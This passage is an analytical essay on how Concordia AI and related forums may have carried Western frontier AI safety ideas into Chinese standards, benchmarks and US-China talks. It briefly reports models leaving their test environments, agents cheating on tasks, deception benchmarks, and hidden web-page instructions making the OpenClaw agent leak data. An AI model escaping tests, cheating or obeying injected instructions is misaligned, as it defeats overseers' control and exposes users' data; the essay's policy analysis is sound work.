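In the speech, he also told foreign ministers that a Chinese think tank with government ties and two government-funded laboratories were already testing models for cyber risks and for "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Few of the ministers could have read the Chinese test reports themselves.

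Kwan Yee Ng helped write the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*, which ministers discussed in Seoul and Bengio presented at Concordia AI's forum in July 2024. She also contributed to the 2026 edition. Her role gives Concordia AI a kind of influence that translating the finished report would not, because writers see the evidence early and can argue about the wording.

In Seoul, Tse asked the review's writers to cover chemistry as well as biology when discussing scientific research that people could misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers biological and chemical weapons together. Many other experts probably wanted the same change, so crediting Tse with it would go too far.

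Concordia AI also presents Western and Chinese work together. In January 2026 it held an event in Singapore with support from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority. SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* lists an update on the international report and a presentation of the Chinese risk framework in the program. Singapore is a convenient location because officials and researchers from both China and the West can attend without visiting a rival's capital.

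### The autumn 2026 visit to the United States

Politico reported on November 18, 2026, that Concordia AI had briefed American AI companies. According to Maxwell's retelling, a delegation went to OpenAI's headquarters in October and spoke to technical staff and other employees about China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington. Its members appeared at a private AI conference in Berkeley and at events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind had taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

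Tse and Ng said the conversations covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow development of more powerful systems. Ng said American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States agreed to do the same. They also asked how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks.

Ng and Tse can explain what Chinese officials have said, but they cannot answer the first question for Beijing. The foreign ministry's public rejection of a slower pace doesn't settle it, because a government might reject a rival's public appeal and still consider a deal that bound both sides equally. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes how each country sees the other as the problem, which makes a public offer from either one unlikely. A private inquiry to a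 Chinese organization is much easier to make, and its staff can take the question back to China.

However, the visit was mainly useful for informing Americans. It shows that people at a leading laboratory wanted to hear from Concordia AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone in the Chinese government learned what they asked. By the time news of it came out, the United States and nine allies had signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China, and Washington was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. American companies may soon find such visits harder to host.

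### Whether the circle is too small

The same people appear at nearly all these events. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists the 14 members of the steering committee for a report that followed a scientific meeting in May 2026. All four founders of the International Dialogues are on the committee. Seven of the 14 had taken part in Concordia AI's 2024 forum: Bengio, Song, Meserole, Tse, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou. Tse, Zhang and Meserole had also shared a panel at the UN's AI for Good summit in 2025, according to Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice*.

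Critics can fairly say that repeated statements from such a group are not independent evidence that China and the West agree. People who doubt the risks are less likely to accept an invitation, and attendees do not speak for their governments. The Singapore report explicitly presents its contributors' views as their own. Few of the people who write binding rules attend, either. Concordia AI's summary of the 2024 forum names speakers from the Shanghai government and CAICT, but none from the CAC.

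Supporters of unofficial talks usually reply that governments cannot negotiate until experts on both sides have built some trust and agreed on terms. Xue and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, defended such talks at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, though they acknowledged that Washington and Beijing might have expected different things from their official dialogue on AI. Matt Sheehan argued there for "safety in parallel", in which experts in each country improve their own practices and share what they learn without waiting for a formal agreement between their leaders. All three take part in unofficial talks, so they have an interest in thinking them worthwhile.

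Graylin and colleagues describe a more concrete version of the argument from a session at WAIC in 2026. Its model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for avoiding dangerous encounters while expecting to remain adversaries. For AI, the two sides would agree on a list of incident types, a way to report them and thresholds for deciding which were urgent. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Washington called it a "loss of control", for example, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether the phrase meant an accident or was an excuse for an attack.

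The evidence that meetings create shared terms is stronger than the evidence that they create trust. The term "red lines" went from a dialogue in Beijing to a ministers' session in Seoul within about two months. But after nearly three years of these dialogues, Graylin's Chinese contacts still doubted that the United States would honor an agreement. Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) that the two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026, but they had many reasons to talk that were unrelated to scientists' meetings.

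The circle's small size is less of a problem if its members can reach decision-makers. Among the Chinese members, Zhou, Xue and Fu all have official positions or contacts. Most of the Americans are professors or heads of nonprofits. Graylin thinks the United States lacks the officials to carry out a technical agreement with China and the political support to sustain it.

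## How much of the agenda reached Chinese policy, and by which route

On September 14, 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework says in its preface that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and it calls for vigilance in case the pace and direction of change escape human control. Western safety researchers have worried about this for years. Concordia AI had put the subject on the program of its Shanghai forum that July, but Chinese newspapers, professors and engineers were discussing it too, so the preface alone can't show how the idea reached TC260.

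### A test of influence

Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the bridging organization bring the idea to China before the official text appeared?
2. Is the wording distinctive? Two texts that both mention "risk" prove nothing, while an unusual phrase or the same list in the same order suggests borrowing.
3. Did anyone from the organization take part in the drafting?
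4. Could the idea have arrived another way?

Sheehan's case of the delivery couriers does well on this test, mainly because people who had advised on the rules confirmed the link. There is no similar testimony for any frontier safety case, so one can only judge how likely each route is.

In February 2024, TC260 advised AI providers to watch for self-replication, deception and help with weapons. It can't have taken these from the best-known red lines, which came from the scientists' meeting in Beijing that March, though some of the same scientists may have raised them earlier.

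TC260 could also have found similar concerns in the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed in November 2023, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes. The declaration covered cyberattacks, biotechnology and problems of control.

### The three versions of the TC260 framework

TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024. The table compares them on three subjects that matter to Western safety researchers.

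| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Discussed as a risk | AI might gain outside resources, copy itself and seek power | One of five principles is to prevent it; the preface warns of recursive self-improvement |
| CBRN weapons | AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | Terrorists might learn to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and missiles | The preface stresses cyberattacks and does not mention these weapons |
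| Open weights | Apparently no warning about criminal misuse | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Bans certain acts by people who download and use open models |

Version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework already gave frontier risks "substantial treatment", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that Version 2.0 kept the same structure but added principles for grading risks by seriousness. Version 2.0 also warned about open models and proposed assessing more carefully how security flaws spread from one model to others. Carnegie Endowment called this remedy unsatisfying but thought it significant that the drafters had acknowledged the danger at all.

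The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) concerns agents, which now have a long appendix with its own risk management framework. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen said that since late 2025 models had gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their mistakes could now do damage in the physical world. Someone following the technology could reach this conclusion without foreign research.

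The preface of 3.0 is a poor guide to how the document treats weapons, because a preface can omit subjects that matter to the drafters. Four days before the release, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had flagged biological risks from AI and loss of control.

In the longer text of 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer told Wen that the new version "drew red lines" (划出了红线) for downloading and using open models. Concordia AI has also accepted open release and asked for conditions on it, but its framework puts most of the duties on the developer before release, whereas these bans apply to people who already have the model.

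### What the wording suggests

The clauses on weapons in versions 1.0 and 2.0 both leave out the radiological part of CBRN and add missiles. A November 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, also lists missiles, next to CBRN. Someone copying from an American company's safety policy would probably have kept "radiological" and would have had no reason to add missiles. The drafters seem to have used the vocabulary of Chinese arms control, whether or not a foreign paper first drew their attention to the problem.

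The heading about AI's "self-awareness" in version 2.0 is also evidence against influence from the Western researchers whose work Concordia AI promotes, because Bengio and colleagues exclude consciousness from their definition.

Recursive self-improvement is a more likely borrowing. The preface of 3.0 uses a distinctive technical phrase, 自我递归提升, which closely matches the English. Concordia AI's forum covered the subject eight weeks before the release, and Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group, was a main speaker. But a draft is usually well advanced eight weeks before publication, and Zhou, who runs a large AI laboratory, hardly needed a forum to learn about self-improving AI.

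### Who took part in the drafting

Tse has said that Concordia AI takes part in national standards committees, which makes a contribution to the framework plausible, but the official announcements don't identify most of the drafters. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two lead drafters, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology center, and refers to the rest only as professional bodies, research institutes and companies. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, describes the drafters of version 2.0 in similarly general terms.

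A related draft guide to the safe use of AI, TC260's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), lists 22 organizations. They include two state banks, data centers under several ministries, the national cyber emergency center, Huawei, Alibaba's cloud company and the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, which has close ties to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI is not on the list, though the list ends with "etc." (等).

That guide lists a Wang Zhiwei and a Zhang Zhen among its individual drafters. An official called Wang Zhiwei from the CAC's data center later explained version 3.0 to the public, and a Zhang Zhen from the cyber emergency center is a vice-chair of the working group. If these are the same people, a fairly small circle of state technical staff writes much of this material. An outside organization could then realistically influence it only by persuading one of them directly or by working through a partner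 already involved in the drafting, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory.

In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang said China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Both officials were talking about ordinary cybersecurity and compliance, though an American safety researcher would recognize the system Li described. Neither mentioned loss of control in the remarks CCTV published.

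### From the framework to standards and tests

The framework is voluntary, but Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, which gives companies a reason to follow it. What they have to do depends on the more detailed documents that TC260 writes afterwards.

Frontier risks tend to be left out at that stage. On September 22, 2025, a week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. They explain how to classify and grade incidents but, as Concordia AI pointed out, don't explicitly address frontier risks. TC260's priorities for 2026 were grading the security of AI applications, measuring companies' security capability, human-like chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents or guardrails could include frontier risks, but none of the six priorities is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

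Concern about chemical weapons reached a higher level of government by a different route. In November 2025 the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Concordia AI thought it was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight this danger. The white paper refers to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Tse had also asked for more attention to chemistry at the Seoul summit in 2024, and the timing fits, but the workshop is a much more direct explanation.

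### CAICT's low ranking of loss of control

Officials can know a Western idea well without giving it as much importance as Westerners do. In a 58-page report in November 2025, CAICT prioritized risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control of a very advanced AI scored very high on severity but low on the other two, so CAICT made it a medium-to-low priority. It rated data leaks from customer-service chatbots and similar systems as less severe but much more likely, and made them a medium priority.

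Many Western safety researchers would object to this method because people can learn from repeated data leaks, while an irreversible loss of control would only have to happen once. The Party's own "bottom-line thinking" could support the same objection. CAICT accepted part of it by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

The report also left out CBRN risks, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance. A senior official's agreement may not be enough to get an idea into their own institution's report.

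On February 10, 2026, CAICT released a new version of its AI Safety Benchmark, which now included deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The published tests for 2025 had covered only false outputs and the security of coding models, so the new list was much broader. But Concordia AI noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of it.

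By October, Hu Naying of CAICT was treating models that leave their test environments as an urgent matter, most likely because CAICT had by then seen some of this behavior in its own tests. Under CAICT's formula, a risk moves up the list when it becomes more likely, even if its estimated severity stays the same.

### Xi Jinping's speech at WAIC

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026 and called for better safeguards against loss of control. His speech is strong evidence that the subject has reached China's top leadership, but it gives almost no indication of who brought it there.

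Concordia AI had been working on loss of control for years before Xi's speech, so it could have influenced the speech. The wording doesn't show whether it did, because *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is an everyday Chinese word that TC260 and CAICT were already using. Nobody outside Xi's staff knows who drafted the speech. Xi also had many other sources. Premier Li Qiang had called human control a red line in January 2024, Zheng Nanning had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and Xi himself had been asking for "controllable" AI since 2018.

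If Concordia AI did influence the speech, it probably did so through several intermediate steps, for instance by helping a scientist or a standards drafter whose work then went up through the bureaucracy. Sheehan had described that kind of process to ChinaTalk two months earlier. He thought official attention had grown largely because of the technology, but also because groups within China had promoted the issue and gained some interest from leaders. He thought the government had begun to consider AI safety but had not yet settled on a position.

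The speech made it safer for everyone else to discuss the subject. That September, the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

### What companies have adopted

The signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish risk frameworks, which is a clearer test than any speech because outsiders can check whether they did it. Zhipu AI signed in Seoul and other Chinese companies joined later, but Labenz found that none of them had kept the promise by the summer of 2026.

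A company that publishes a framework has not necessarily done much to control its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published policies and found that every company was below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped". Chinese companies are behind, but the gap may therefore be smaller in what companies do about loss of control than in what they publish.

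Chinese industry has made its commitments collectively instead. At WAIC in July 2025, CAICT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others released an expanded version of the December 2024 safety pledge. It added commitments to prevent frontier risks and increase international cooperation, according to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a set of commitments on agents under the same industry alliance. Tse sits on the alliance's safety committee, so Concordia AI may have had a part in this work, but CAICT leads the alliance and could have written both texts from the Seoul commitments.

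Few Chinese models have published safety results so far; SemiAnalysis put the share at 3.6 percent. If the pledges are working as intended, that share should rise for models released after 2025.

The open-weight risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, is the best evidence of direct influence on a company. Concordia AI had developed the method earlier, its staff co-wrote the framework, and the wording is distinctive, so no other route is needed to explain the influence. But the framework doesn't oblige Z.AI to do anything, so its practical effect is small.

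Some companies are doing more. In October 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter covered a new safety department at ByteDance, Kimi's efforts to curb cyberattacks, and DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from cheating on tasks. CISS noted that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.AI had both discussed AGI in public and stressed safety testing and responsible deployment. These may be signs of a real change in the industry, but companies have commercial reasons to stop their agents from cheating and their models from helping hackers.

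### Other routes for the same ideas

Senior Chinese scientists have their own foreign contacts. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, as founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, can talk to Yoshua Bengio directly. At Tsinghua's security center, Lu (鲁) and colleagues produced a Chinese report on misuse a month after their own talks in Munich. Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA also grew out of this elite circle.

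The World Internet Conference's November 2025 report is one of the clearest examples of a foreigner helping to draft a document. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led it, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. It called for joint early warning of catastrophic risks and for emergency procedures that could halt a model's deployment. The CAC runs the conference, so CAC officials were likely to see the report.

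A year later the same committee published another report on frontier safety. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, noticed its "Western-style vocabulary" and took it as a sign that China was ready to discuss more than content. The experts had reached the CAC's 2025 conference, but official summaries of its opening sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

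Younger researchers can follow Western work directly. Those at the Tsinghua safety hub are inspired by Western groups such as METR, and they can read the English papers and rerun the experiments themselves. The technology company with a daily AI-written report on the American safety debate doesn't need people to do the initial reading.

Events can prompt officials to act faster than any of these people can. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its user, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On February 5 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March the national cyber emergency center warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the phrase got more than a million views on the social network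 Xiaohongshu. TC260 drafted a guide that covered the agent from installation to removal.

These agencies already knew that agents mattered, because millions of people were watching. But they still needed to know what could go wrong, and experts who had prepared could tell them. The industry alliance had worked on agent safety before the craze, and Chinese and international media cited Concordia AI on the subject during it. A shock may therefore make a bridging organization more useful, even when the organization played no part in starting the policy.

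Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had a similar effect on diplomacy in the spring of 2026. But Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that people in Chinese industry were still thinking mostly about chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese experts also asked why the United States kept leading the conversation on AI safety when it lacked a basic federal framework. However good their ideas are, organizations that bring American ideas to China have to answer that question.

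### Beijing's refusal to slow down

The agenda's influence is most clearly limited on the pace of development. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that the world should slow down frontier AI. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance.

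Guo's reply is less clear than it looks, because Amodei had asked both for a slower pace and for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers. Any Chinese government would have rejected these restrictions, so Guo's remark does not show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally and left out the chip controls.

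Other evidence suggests that Beijing would still be reluctant. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework the same day Guo spoke. The framework warns about self-improving AI but makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

An emergency pause is more acceptable than a general one. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has argued that the State Council should be able to suspend, under strict conditions, the development or deployment of an AI technology that threatens human survival. The World Internet Conference's experts proposed halting risky experiments once someone had identified a catastrophic danger, and Tse suggested something similar in Seoul. All three proposals would let companies continue as usual until a model crossed a danger threshold, so they would constrain a country that is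 trying to catch up much less. For a bridging organization, they are probably the most promising version of the idea.

### The official talks with Washington

Beijing was preparing for talks with the United States even as it rejected Amodei's essay. The two governments had held only one official AI meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue during Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

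The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that the two sides would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

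In a speech on November 10, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report on the speech, adds that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. A week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

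Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Michelle Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

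Some Americans doubt that China is sincere about AI talks. Chris McGuire, who helped tighten export controls under President Biden, predicts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue backed by maximum pressure on chips. In *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), an expert told Axios that China had used the earlier talks mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. She would take the new talks seriously if China sent technical experts. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* mentions the same weakness in the Geneva talks but points out that AI has since advanced a great deal and China has become more attentive to its risks.

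Unofficial meetings may have contributed to the incident channel. Concordia AI's 2025 Shanghai workshop on AI crises, and another it helped host beside the Munich Security Conference in early 2026, both came before the September agreement. But governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and after Mythos any diplomat could have thought of one for AI. The two governments have so far announced only that a channel will exist. If the official rules eventually include incident types and thresholds much like those unofficial groups have discussed, the case for influence will be much stronger.

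### Whether the bridge supplies words or widens the choices

One view is that bridging organizations give Chinese officials a modern vocabulary, drawn from foreign research, for policies China wanted anyway. The state has always wanted to stop terrorists, hackers and uncontrolled technology. This would explain why China readily adopted concerns about misuse but rejected the pause, and why the organizations never passed on subjects that clashed with Party rule or economic growth. It would also explain why frontier risks appear in the framework but get so little space in TC260's list of standards to write.

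The other view is that the organizations broaden what officials consider. A regulator whose main job is policing online content might not think to test whether a model deceives its developers or copies itself. Someone had to suggest such tests, explain how to run them, and make them respectable. CAICT's benchmark is good evidence for this view because CAICT had been narrowing its published tests before it added deception and loss of control.

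The first view seems right about misuse. China had its own arms-control vocabulary for weapons and its own cybersecurity agencies, and would probably have reached similar policies without much help. The second is more convincing for loss of control, which did not clearly fall to any part of the Chinese bureaucracy and which CAICT still ranked below chatbot data leaks in late 2025. Even there, the credit belongs to a loose group that includes Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Shanghai AI Laboratory and foreign scientists as well as Concordia AI. The idea would almost certainly have reached Chinese policymakers without Concordia AI, though perhaps later and with fewer usable tests.

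The two views also lead to different predictions. If foreign research only supplies vocabulary, loss of control will stay in prefaces and speeches while companies go on testing for banned content. If it widens the choices open to policymakers, some tests for loss of control should become requirements. In spring 2026, Concordia AI expected that one of the first tasks of Zhou Bowen's working group would be a new plan for China's AI safety standards. It would be better evidence for the second view than anything available so far if that plan included a standard requiring developers to test for self-replication before release, and the names of the people who wrote the standard were published.
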